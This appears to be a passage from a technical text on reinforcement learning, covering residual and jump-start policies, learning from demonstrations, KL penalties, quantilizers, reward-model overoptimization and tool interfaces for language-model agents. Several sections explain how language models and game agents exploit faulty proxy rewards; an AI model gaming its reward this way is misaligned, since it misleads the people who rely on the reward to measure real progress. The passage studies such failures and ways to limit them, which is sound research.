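A residual policy needs its base controller for as long as the robot operates, which can be a problem if that controller is a slow planner. Silver and colleagues stored one planner's actions for 500 states because running it at every step would have taken too long.

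*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* removes the base controller by the end of training. At each step, either the base or the learner chooses the whole action. The learner acts if the critic's rating of its action exceeds the best rating so far in that attempt by a set margin. Otherwise, the learner acts with probability $p\lambda^k$ at step $k$. With $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, this probability starts at 50 per cent and falls to 17 per cent after ten steps, so the base usually controls the later steps. Both $p$ and $\lambda$ rise to 1 over training, after which the learner acts alone.

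In the paper's tests, this method reached the goal more reliably than the other methods tested throughout training, including after the base controller was no longer used. Its theoretical guarantees assume that the base controller already reaches the goal with high probability, so they would not cover a controller like the noisy-sensor one, which succeeded only 15 per cent of the time.

*Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has an imitation policy and a learner each propose an action, and the robot executes the one with the higher estimated value. Starting from a much worse imitation policy lowered early performance but hardly affected the final result. Other groups report mixed results. The method was the strongest competitor in some of Dodeja and colleagues' tests, but averaged 20 per cent success in Su and colleagues' comparison, below the 25 per cent for imitation alone.

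### When the base gets in the way

Some of the base controller's mistakes are too large or too sudden to correct. In Silver and colleagues' slippery-block task, the base controller often pushed the block off the table. Suppose the block falls whenever the hand pushes it faster than 0.5 metres per second. If the base controller pushes at 1 metre per second and the correction can change this by at most 0.2, the slowest possible push is 0.8 metres per second, so the block falls however long the correction is trained. A correction that switches on only near contact can fail in the same way if the base controller brings the hand in too fast or at the wrong angle.

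To check whether a failure can be fixed by corrections within the bound, the engineer can restart the failed attempt from progressively earlier moments and let a person choose the corrections. If the person cannot save the attempt from any starting point, the engineer needs a wider bound or a better base controller. If the person succeeds, the task is possible within the bound, and the learner needs more training or better guidance.

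The learner may also have to push against the base at every step, as in the peg example, where the base keeps pulling the hand back towards the wrong point. Some controllers also add up past errors and push harder until the error disappears, so they will gradually cancel any steady correction, just as they would cancel a steady push from outside.

One solution is to correct the controller's target instead of its output. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Residual Compliant Policy* with a controller that yields when the robot touches something. They started with seven demonstrations across three pushing and flipping tasks and generated many more examples in simulation. With the correction, a real robot succeeded in all 40 trials with new object positions, compared with 35 without it.

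A correction can also preserve behavior that the reward does not require. In the demonstrations for Iavorskaia and colleagues' lid task, one edge of the lid went in before the other. The policy that learned complete actions sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. The corrected policy succeeded every time, inserting the edges in that order, perhaps because it began from the demonstrations.

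But the corrected policy also remained slow. It took 5.98 seconds to insert the lid, only slightly less than its base's 6.79, while the policy that learned complete actions took 2.04. The robot made seven decisions per second, with a reward of 10 for success and a discount rate of 0.97. Ignoring the penalties, the discounted value of success at the start of an attempt is about 6.5 if insertion takes 2.04 seconds and 2.8 if it takes 5.98, so the reward strongly favoured faster insertion. Iavorskaia and colleagues did not test why the corrected policy stayed slow. Their training also penalised large corrections and rewarded similarity to human actions, either of which could have kept the robot close to the demonstrated pace.

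## Keeping the learner close to a reference policy

The robot that was slow to insert lids may have stayed slow because its training rewarded it for acting like a person. Many designers deliberately encourage this kind of imitation. They pick a reference policy, such as a human demonstrator or a language model that already writes well, and train the learner to stay close to it. This lets them pass on knowledge that would be hard to write as a formula or a list of allowed actions.

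### Learning from demonstrations

An agent that learns by replaying stored experience can start with recordings of a person in its store. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) found that agents that only started with these recordings did worse on two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, than agents that also learned to imitate the person. A recording shows only the actions the person took, so the network has to guess the values of the other actions. Q-learning then updates its estimates using the highest value, even when that value is a guess.

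Hester and colleagues therefore add a margin loss in every recorded state:

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\big] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the person took, and $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the network values the person's action at 5 and an untried action at 7. The loss is $7 + 0.8 - 5 = 2.8$, and it reaches zero only when the network values the person's action at least 0.8 higher than every other action.

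The agent first trains on the recordings alone and then starts to play. It never deletes the recordings, and the margin loss continues to apply to them. If the untried action really is worth more, Q-learning and the margin loss conflict in that state until training ends.

A person played each of 42 games between three and twelve times. In the first million steps of training, agents given recordings of this play outscored the same algorithm without them in 41 games, and the unaided agents needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In the hardest games, agents replayed the recordings more often as training went on, because the recordings became useful again whenever an agent reached a new screen.

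Agents trained with the recordings beat the best demonstration in 14 games, so the recordings did not limit them to human play. One of these games was Road Runner, where agents typically learn to exploit the scoring in a way people don't. Agents with recordings eventually scored as well there as agents without them, probably by finding the same exploit.

A designer can also weaken the pull toward the reference policy as training proceeds. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, used 25 demonstrations per task to train a simulated hand with 24 joints. Imitation alone usually failed. In the hammering task, the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. They then added reinforcement learning and kept an imitation term in each update, with a weight proportional to $0.1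 \times 0.95^k$ at iteration $k$, which halves about every 14 iterations.

Their results compare putting knowledge of the solution in demonstrations with putting it in the reward. The table gives the hours of simulated robot time each set-up needed to reach 90 per cent success.

| Task | Demonstrations, reward only for success | Shaped reward | Reward only for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object | 5.8 | 98 | Never |
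| Hammering | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 | Never |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

The shaped rewards also produced odd-looking grips and policies that failed when the object's size or weight changed. Policies trained with demonstrations worked much better under these changes. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that people know robust ways to handle objects but struggle to express them as a reward function.

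The pen task is an exception to this explanation. People found the pen hard to turn in virtual reality, where they couldn't feel it, so the demonstrations came from an agent that had trained for a long time on a shaped reward. Any flaws in that reward could pass into the new policy through the demonstrations.

### Letting a guide go first

The reference policy can also act in the learner's place for part of each attempt. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a guide policy takes the first $h$ steps and the learner takes the rest. At first the guide takes nearly all the steps. Each time the two together perform well enough, $h$ is reduced, until the learner acts alone.

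The earlier task requires six correct moves in a row with four actions to choose from, so a random learner solves it once in 4,096 attempts. Suppose a guide that gets each move right half the time takes the first five moves. It gets all five right once in 32 attempts, and the learner guesses the last move correctly a quarter of the time, so the first success takes 128 attempts on average. If the learner remembers the correct move and the guide then takes only four, the next stage takes 64 attempts on average, and the later ones take 32, 16, 8 and 4. The total is 252 attempts, even though the guide alone solves the task only once in 64.

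The guide needs to reach good states but does not need to choose good actions there. Uchendu and colleagues prove that, if it reaches them, the experience a simple learner needs grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the task. In one of their examples of what can go wrong, a guide stands still in a maze and holds the learner back until the guide's turn has been reduced to zero steps.

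The benefit was largest when demonstrations were scarce. With guides trained on 20 demonstrations, a simulated robot learned to pick up any object 91 per cent of the time. The best competing method reached 33 per cent, and the same algorithm reached 0 per cent when the demonstrations were only put in its store. With 20,000 demonstrations, every method scored between 92 and 95 per cent. Choosing $h$ at random in each attempt worked about as well in the end as shrinking it, so the good starting states seem to matter more than their order.

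*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the guide as changing the distribution of starting states. The guide adds nothing to the reward or the learner's objective, and it is removed by the end of training. Rajeswaran and colleagues add an imitation term to the objective and fade it towards zero, while Hester and colleagues keep their margin loss throughout training. The guide and the fading imitation term can still influence which policy the learner finds, and Uchendu and colleagues warn that this policy may inherit the guide's biases.

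### A penalty for moving away

Language-model trainers usually keep the reference policy in the objective throughout training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. They then train the language model to write texts with high predicted reward, minus a KL penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective for complete texts $x$ as

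$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, and the second sum is the KL divergence. The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the learner must gain to offset a given departure from $\pi_0$.

We can find the best policy by guessing its form and checking the guess. Let

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

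$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, a better one with a reward of 1 and a worse one with a reward of 0. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often it gives that answer.

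| Probability under the reference policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 45% | 99.96% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top row shows an incentive distortion. A policy that always gives the better answer has a true return of 1, and the reference policy has a true return of 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the first policy's penalty is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, which lowers its total to −1.3. The reference policy has no penalty and keeps its 0.1, so the penalty reverses their ranking.

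The bottom row shows that if the reference policy never gives an answer, the penalty for giving it even occasionally is infinite, so no value of $\beta$ makes it worthwhile. A network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but one in a million has nearly the same effect at $\beta = 0.1$. Even a 20-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about one in a million, although other phrasings of the same answer may add to it.

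A smaller $\beta$ reduces both effects. With $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of the one-in-a-million answer rises to 99.8 per cent. If the better answer has reference probability $p$ below one half, it becomes the more likely one when $\beta$ is below $1/\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. That threshold is 0.46 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.07 for $p = 10^{-6}$.

The designer could set a hard limit instead of a penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) defines a learner that considers only policies whose KL divergence from the reference is below a limit, and picks the one with the highest value. In the two-answer example, a limit of about 0.41 gives the same best policy as $\beta = 0.5$. The hard limit only restricts which policies the learner can choose, because the policies within it keep their true ranking.

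### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, which says how to update a belief on new evidence. The reference policy is the prior belief, the factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of 1 favours an answer by a factor of 7.4. A larger $\beta$ makes the same reward weaker evidence.

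On this reading, the penalty does more than protect against a faulty reward. Without it, the best policy produces only the text with the highest reward. That would make it a poor language model even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because people want fluent and varied text. The penalty preserves some of the reference policy's variety.

The Bayesian view also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. Suppose a chat assistant must never swear. The designer can define the target by giving every text with a swear word zero probability and scaling up the rest. This works like an action mask and leaves the relative probabilities of the other texts unchanged. The designer can then train a model towards that target, or discard any text with a swear word and sample again.

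Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$. It also takes the reward model as given. If the reward model is wrong, the learner updates on bad evidence, and a reasonable prior only limits the damage.

### A limit on expected harm

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) sets that limit with a number, $q$. It ranks actions by the proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, such as one over the actions a person might take. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, chooses from the top tenth.

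Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the key property. If $D(a)$ is the base probability of an action, the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

Suppose a person causes a serious accident once in 10,000 attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most once in 100. These limits hold even if the accident gets the highest proxy reward.

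A KL penalty gives no such bound unless the rewards are bounded. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, suppose the one-in-a-million answer is harmful and the proxy reward wrongly assigns it a 1. The learner then gives that answer about 22,000 times as often as the reference policy does. If the proxy reward assigns it a 2, the learner gives it almost every time. A 0.1-quantilizer would give it at most ten times in a million in either case.

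This protection depends on the base distribution. If people often cause accidents, ten times as many may be intolerable. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that chooses from the top tenth at each of six steps can make a particular sequence of actions a million times more likely than under the base distribution.

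Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on what the designer left out of the reward. Suppose half of a demonstrator's actions do hidden harm worth −100 and the other half do hidden good worth 100. These effects average to zero, but the quantilizer may keep only the harmful half. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when hidden effects can do only a limited amount of good.

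In Carey's three experiments, agents that fully maximised a faulty reward exploited it, and quantilizers earned more true reward than they did. In one task, the faulty reward favoured leaning forward, so a simulated hopping robot that fully maximised it fell over. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in this hopping task, when it learned from the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied. Limited data may partly explain this, since 1 per cent of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

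### How well anchoring prevents reward hacking

Many trainers hope that a KL penalty will stop a language model from exploiting its reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this with a large reward model in the role of the human judges. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy reward models, trained language models on the proxies' scores, and then checked the results against the large model. The scores from the large model, which they call gold scores, first rose and then fell while the proxy scores kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

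$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For illustration, take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The gold score then peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back to its starting value at about 55. Larger proxy models and more training data postponed or reduced the fall.

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, models trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be very sensitive to the training settings.

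They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a learner has optimised the reward. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score achieves a similar proxy score to reinforcement learning with much less divergence. A small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a great deal within a tight KL limit.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. In that study, another language model judged the answers.

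Whether a penalty can work depends partly on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls very quickly with size, from heavy-tailed ones. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward despite the penalty, while being no more useful than the original model.

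For example, suppose an error larger than $M$ has probability $1/M^2$ under the reference policy. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. A learner that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time raises its average proxy reward by at least 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.13. The other 99 per cent of its answers are no better than before. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 10 is so rare that giving such answers 1 per cent of the time requires a divergence of about 0.48, and doing so raises the average proxy reward by only about 0.1.

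Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They prove that, with such errors, a weak enough penalty allows very high true reward. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores still fell. Gao and colleagues calculate that the gold score would keep rising if gold scores were normally distributed and the proxy's errors were independent of them and either bounded or normally distributed. At least one of these conditions must have failed, perhaps because the proxy's errors were worse on the unusual texts that the trained model had learned to write.

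### Penalising unusual situations

A penalty on changes in action probabilities can stay small even when the learner ends up in very different situations. Suppose the reference policy matches ordinary drivers, 1 per cent of whom stop at the end of a motorway on-ramp instead of merging, and whoever stops stays there for 1,000 steps. A policy that always stops differs from the reference policy in only that one choice. Its KL divergence from the reference is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ in total, or less than 0.005 per step, yet it spends nearly all its time in a situation that ordinary drivers rarely face.

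Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), therefore compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which is the average ratio of the new frequency to the old one, minus 1. For the driver who always stops, the ratio is about 100 and the divergence about 99.

Suppose the proxy reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy. With both rewards in units of their standard deviations, they prove that

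$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$. With the same proxy gain and a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The driver who always stops would need a proxy gain of about 6 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

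*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the resulting penalty weight as the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The weight is zero for a perfect proxy and grows as the correlation $r$ falls. Designers can use this formula to choose the penalty's strength, for which the Bayesian account gives no guidance, but they have to estimate $r$, which requires some measurements of the true reward. The penalty also still keeps the learner out of situations the reference policy never visits, because the divergence is infinite for any policy that enters them.

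### Dropping the penalty for reasoning models

Since 2025, many engineers have trained language models on mathematics and similar problems with no KL penalty at all. The reward comes from a program that checks each final answer, not from a learned model of human preferences. If the check is nearly perfect, $r$ is close to 1, and the formula above suggests that the model needs little anchoring to prevent reward hacking.

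The best-known example is *DAPO* (2025). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answer scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DAPO* discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, since those answers would all get the same score.

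The method still limits how much each update can change a token's probability, but it measures the change from a recent version of the model, not from the original. This slows the model's drift from the original but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go. For example, if each update can raise a probability by a fifth of its current value, a token that starts at 1 per cent can pass 50 per cent after 22 updates.

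Engineers disagree about whether to remove the penalty. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) says that removing it encourages exploration but may let the model drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in removing it, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses *DAPO* as its baseline. *DAPO* also made several other changes, so its popularity is not good evidence about the effect of removing the penalty.

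According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey (2024), training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the growing penalty outweighs the reward. ProRL, a method for much longer training, therefore keeps the penalty but replaces the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the model. To keep the model's answers varied, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), also on prolonged training, borrows *DAPO*'s looser limit on upward changes and its filtering of questions.

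Resetting the reference policy to the learner's current policy during training weakens the constraint. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, every round multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ again. With $\beta = 0.1$, the one-in-a-million answer rises to 2 per cent in the first round and 99.8 per cent in the second, the same result as one round with $\beta = 0.05$. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero after any number of rounds.

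### Whether training goes beyond the original model

Even without the penalty, the starting policy influences what the model learns, because the model can learn only from answers it produces. If it writes 16 answers to a question at a time, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance appears about once in 62,500 groups of 16.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests how much this matters by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose an untrained model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set. Its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256 is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92 per cent. Now suppose training raises the chance to 90 per cent on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

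The paper compares several families of models and training algorithms, and concludes that the original models were already capable of the reasoning seen in the trained ones. Training made correct answers more frequent on some problems, but on others the original model could find a solution that the trained one could not.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of this diagnosis but shows a way to overcome the limitation. The method first uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the model's limits, then provides teacher guidance on them and uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

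The result is evidence that training can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do this, because the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, much as human players did for the Atari agents. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem will also usually fail in all 256 attempts, so a higher score may only mean that training made a rare solution more common.

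An engineer can run the same measurement before choosing how strongly to penalize a model for moving away from the reference policy. If the original model sometimes solves the problems that matter, a smaller $\beta$ or an occasional reset may be enough. If it never succeeds in several hundred attempts, removing the penalty is unlikely to help much by itself, and it is better to start with demonstrations or a teacher.

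## Designing tools and interfaces for language-model agents

A language model can only write text, whatever its training. To repair a program or order a laptop, it needs a harness that turns its text into operations. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness. It divides the harness into six parts, which handle the model's observations, its context, the control loop, its actions, stored files and state, and checks on the results.

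### How text becomes an operation

The designer usually starts with a list of tools. Each entry, known as a tool schema, names an operation, describes it and lists its arguments. The harness sends this list to the model along with the user's request. Suppose the model's reply names the tool `read_file` and the path `config.py`. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the argument matches the schema, reads the file, and adds its contents to the text the model receives next. This repeats until the model stops calling tools.

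Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, write one step of the loop as

$$x_t = \Phi(C_t, o_t, h_t), \qquad y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t), \qquad a_t = D(y_t)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the available operations $C_t$, the latest observation $o_t$ and the history $h_t$ into text. The model $\pi$ writes a reply $y_t$, and the decoder $D$ turns it into an action, or into an error if the reply matches no operation. Another function then turns the outcome into a message for the next step.

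The tool list and argument formats define the agent's action space, and the messages the tools return determine what its policy can respond to. If a search tool returns only the first 50 matches, the agent cannot react to the 51st unless another call reveals it.

Long tool lists also use many input tokens, because the model keeps nothing between requests and the harness has to send the list every time. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tested harnesses with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to publish a list of tools. The code-hosting site GitHub publishes 44 tools. Four harnesses sent all 44 descriptions with every request. A fifth instead sent one tool for looking up descriptions and another for calling any tool by name. Its successful runs used a median of about 71,000 input tokens, against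 217,000 for the other four. Only one harness worked this way, so some other feature of it could explain the difference.

### Calls, commands, code and clicks

Suppose an agent has to change the delivery date of an order. A designer could let it do this in several ways:

| Interface | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose calls | Calls `set_delivery_date` with an order and a date | The designer may have left out a tool the task needs |
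| Curated command set | Calls a general `update_record` command | The agent has to know the names of the fields |
| Free code execution | Writes a script that uses the company's programming interface (API) | The script can do anything its account can do |
| Mouse and keyboard | Opens the order, clicks on the date and types a new one | One change takes many steps |

Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, a 2024 system for repairing software, with the first experimental evidence that a better interface can substantially improve results without a change of model. In CodeAct, also from 2024, the agent acts by writing executable code, so one script can change 40 delivery dates in a loop that would otherwise take 40 single-purpose calls.

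Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared three interfaces on 729 tasks across three business platforms. One agent had ready-made MCP tools, another controlled a browser, and the third wrote commands and code in a terminal. These are the success rates, in per cent, with the model GPT-5.4:

| Platform and number of ready-made tools | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
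|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (83) | 18.5 | 69.4 | 77.0 |
| GitLab (81) | 47.9 | 81.4 | 71.3 |
| ERPNext (7) | 62.8 | 72.5 | 70.0 |

One task was to order an iPad. The agent with ready-made tools found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed. The restriction loss was therefore the full value of the task. The terminal agent made several mistakes with quotation marks and web addresses, then corrected them and placed the order.

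ERPNext's seven tools did better than ServiceNow's 83 because they were general commands for creating, reading, changing and deleting any kind of record. When Bechard and colleagues gave the agent a single general tool for calling the platform's API, it closed nearly the whole gap with the terminal. The range of operations the tools allowed therefore mattered most, and the terminal was only one way to provide it. The researchers used public tool sets without extending them, so a more complete set could also have narrowed the gap.

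Terminal agents also fail at some tasks that are easy in a browser. In ServiceNow, an administrator can act as another user with two clicks in the browser. The terminal agent never managed this because it did not know to copy the browser cookies that the operation depends on. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. An agent that always picked the right interface would have solved 89 per cent of the tasks.

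Giving the model both interfaces did not achieve this. Sonnet solved 72.1 per cent of the ServiceNow tasks with both, slightly fewer than with either one alone. It used the browser for 82 per cent of its calls, although its instructions recommended the terminal for work on data. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79.1 per cent with the terminal alone and 83.0 per cent with both. As with options, the agent still has to choose well among the extra actions.

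### The same operations in a different notation

Bechard and colleagues' agents differed in what they could do, whereas Shi and colleagues changed only the notation. They wrote one list of operations for each of three text environments (household tasks, online shopping and science experiments), and a program presented each list either as MCP tools with named arguments or as typed commands. The command line accepted only the listed commands, so both versions had the same policy set.

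Changing the notation still affected performance, sometimes by a lot. Qwen3-14B succeeded at 56.7 per cent of the household tasks with commands and 20.1 per cent with MCP tools. In the shop, it scored 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP. Neither notation was better overall. Across 18 combinations of model and environment, commands scored higher in ten and MCP in eight. Qwen3-14B's gap on the household tasks was the only one of 11 points or more.

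Shi and colleagues also compared 2,004 pairs of runs that started the same way. In 94.3 per cent of the pairs, the runs diverged in an action, an error or a recovery, often early. Some of this may be chance, since a model that samples its replies can act differently even with the same interface.

A more informative test kept the situation fixed and swapped individual parts of the interface, such as the reply format or the error messages. The reply format often had the largest effect. For one model in the household environment, it changed the rate of badly formed actions by 84 percentage points. The notation also affected recovery from mistakes. When the smallest model made one in the shop, its next attempt was valid 77 per cent of the time with MCP and 50 per cent with commands.

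These results suggest a remedy that doesn't change the tools. In Shi and colleagues' method, DART, the model first chooses an operation and its arguments in a neutral form, then writes them in the required notation. If only the notation is wrong, the harness keeps the choice and asks for a correction. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points across all six combinations of environment and notation. There were only four cases in which the correction step could run, so most of the gain probably came from separating the choice of action from its notation.

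The rest of the harness can matter more than the notation. Alier Forment and colleagues ran one small software task in seven harnesses and checked the result in the repository. When every harness used only the command line, the median input per successful run ranged from 14,660 tokens in the most economical harness to 410,797 in the least. Adding MCP to the same harness and model multiplied token use by anywhere from 0.43 to 29, but most of those ratios were within the normal variation between identical runs. The difference between harnesses was far larger than that variation, though the highest median comes from only two runs.

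### Reliability without a higher average

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that repair software. The researchers tested three models on 65 real bugs with six sets of tools, running each combination ten times, for 11,700 attempts in all. The basic set was a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Other sets added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing; a search tool that accepted plain English; or a place to write notes. One replaced the shell with Python code. A shell can already do all of this, so the six sets gave the agents nearly the same abilities.

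So were the average success rates, but the tools changed how reliably the agents succeeded. To measure this, Xu and colleagues estimated the chance that $k$ attempts at the same bug would all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With ten attempts and $k = 9$, a bug counts as 1 if the agent fixed it every time, 0.1 if it fixed it nine times, and 0 if it fixed it eight times or fewer. An agent that always fixes the same half of the bugs and one that fixes each bug half the time both have an average success rate of 50 per cent. The first has a 50 per cent chance of fixing a random bug nine times in a row, while the second has a chance of $0.5^9$, or 0.2 per cent.

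Only the simple tools improved this measure for all three models. For the weakest, Qwen3Coder-30B, it rose from 0.020 to 0.094 with ten attempts per bug and from 0.027 to 0.087 with 30, so the improvement was not due to the small number of attempts. The two stronger models gained much less.

Agents that wrote Python took 41.6 per cent fewer steps and used 56.3 per cent fewer tokens than agents with only the shell, because they could put several operations in one program. But the weakest model became even less reliable with Python, with a score of 0.002. With the plain-English search, agents found more of the relevant files, but their repairs were much the same. The notes made little difference, since the models mostly wrote down what they would have reasoned anyway.

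### Designing a file-editing tool

A file-editing tool illustrates these choices. Suppose an agent has to change a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds in a 2,000-line file. It can replace `timeout = 30` with a shell command, but a careless command also changes the same text in an unrelated function. Rewriting the whole file would take about 20,000 tokens at ten tokens per line, and the model could accidentally alter another line.

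If a tool replaces lines by number, earlier edits can make the agent's line numbers out of date. For example, if the agent inserts three lines near the top of a file, the text it saw on line 140 moves to line 143, and an edit to line 140 then overwrites the wrong text.

A better format has three arguments: the file's path, the exact old text and the new text. Xu and colleagues included a text-replacement tool of this kind in their simple set. The designer can make it stricter by allowing a change only when the old text occurs exactly once. The returned message should then help the agent take its next step:

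| What happens | What the tool returns |
|---|---|
| One match | The changed lines and a few lines around them |
| No match | A notice that the file is unchanged, with the most similar lines |
| Two matches | Both line numbers and a request for more of the surrounding text |
| No such file | The paths of files with similar names |

This format makes some mistakes impossible. The agent cannot change two places with one call or edit at an outdated line number. If the old text has changed since the agent last read it, the edit fails and leaves the newer version in place. The harness also writes the new text directly to the file, so a stray quotation mark cannot break a shell command.

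The format cannot stop the agent from writing the wrong value or editing the wrong file. Xu and colleagues counted errors per attempt for Qwen3Coder-30B. With the simple tools, edits that broke the program fell from 1.64 to 0.19 and badly formed commands from 0.96 to 0.01, but errors such as a wrong path rose from 0.52 to 0.97. Xu and colleagues suggest that the simple tools, being stricter, may have reported mistakes that a shell command would have missed. The stronger models made few errors of any kind with the shell, which may explain why they gained less. They also used more tokens with the simple tools, because they split up work they would have combined in one shell command.

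The designer might go further and reject any edit that leaves the program with invalid syntax. This prevents more mistakes but can block good work. To add error handling in Python, an agent might insert `try:` above a block of code and then add the matching `except`. The program is invalid between the two edits, so the tool would reject the first one. The restriction loss is zero if the agent thinks to replace the whole block at once. Making the edit and returning a warning would be safer when the agent is likely to need several steps.

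### Interfaces that agents write themselves

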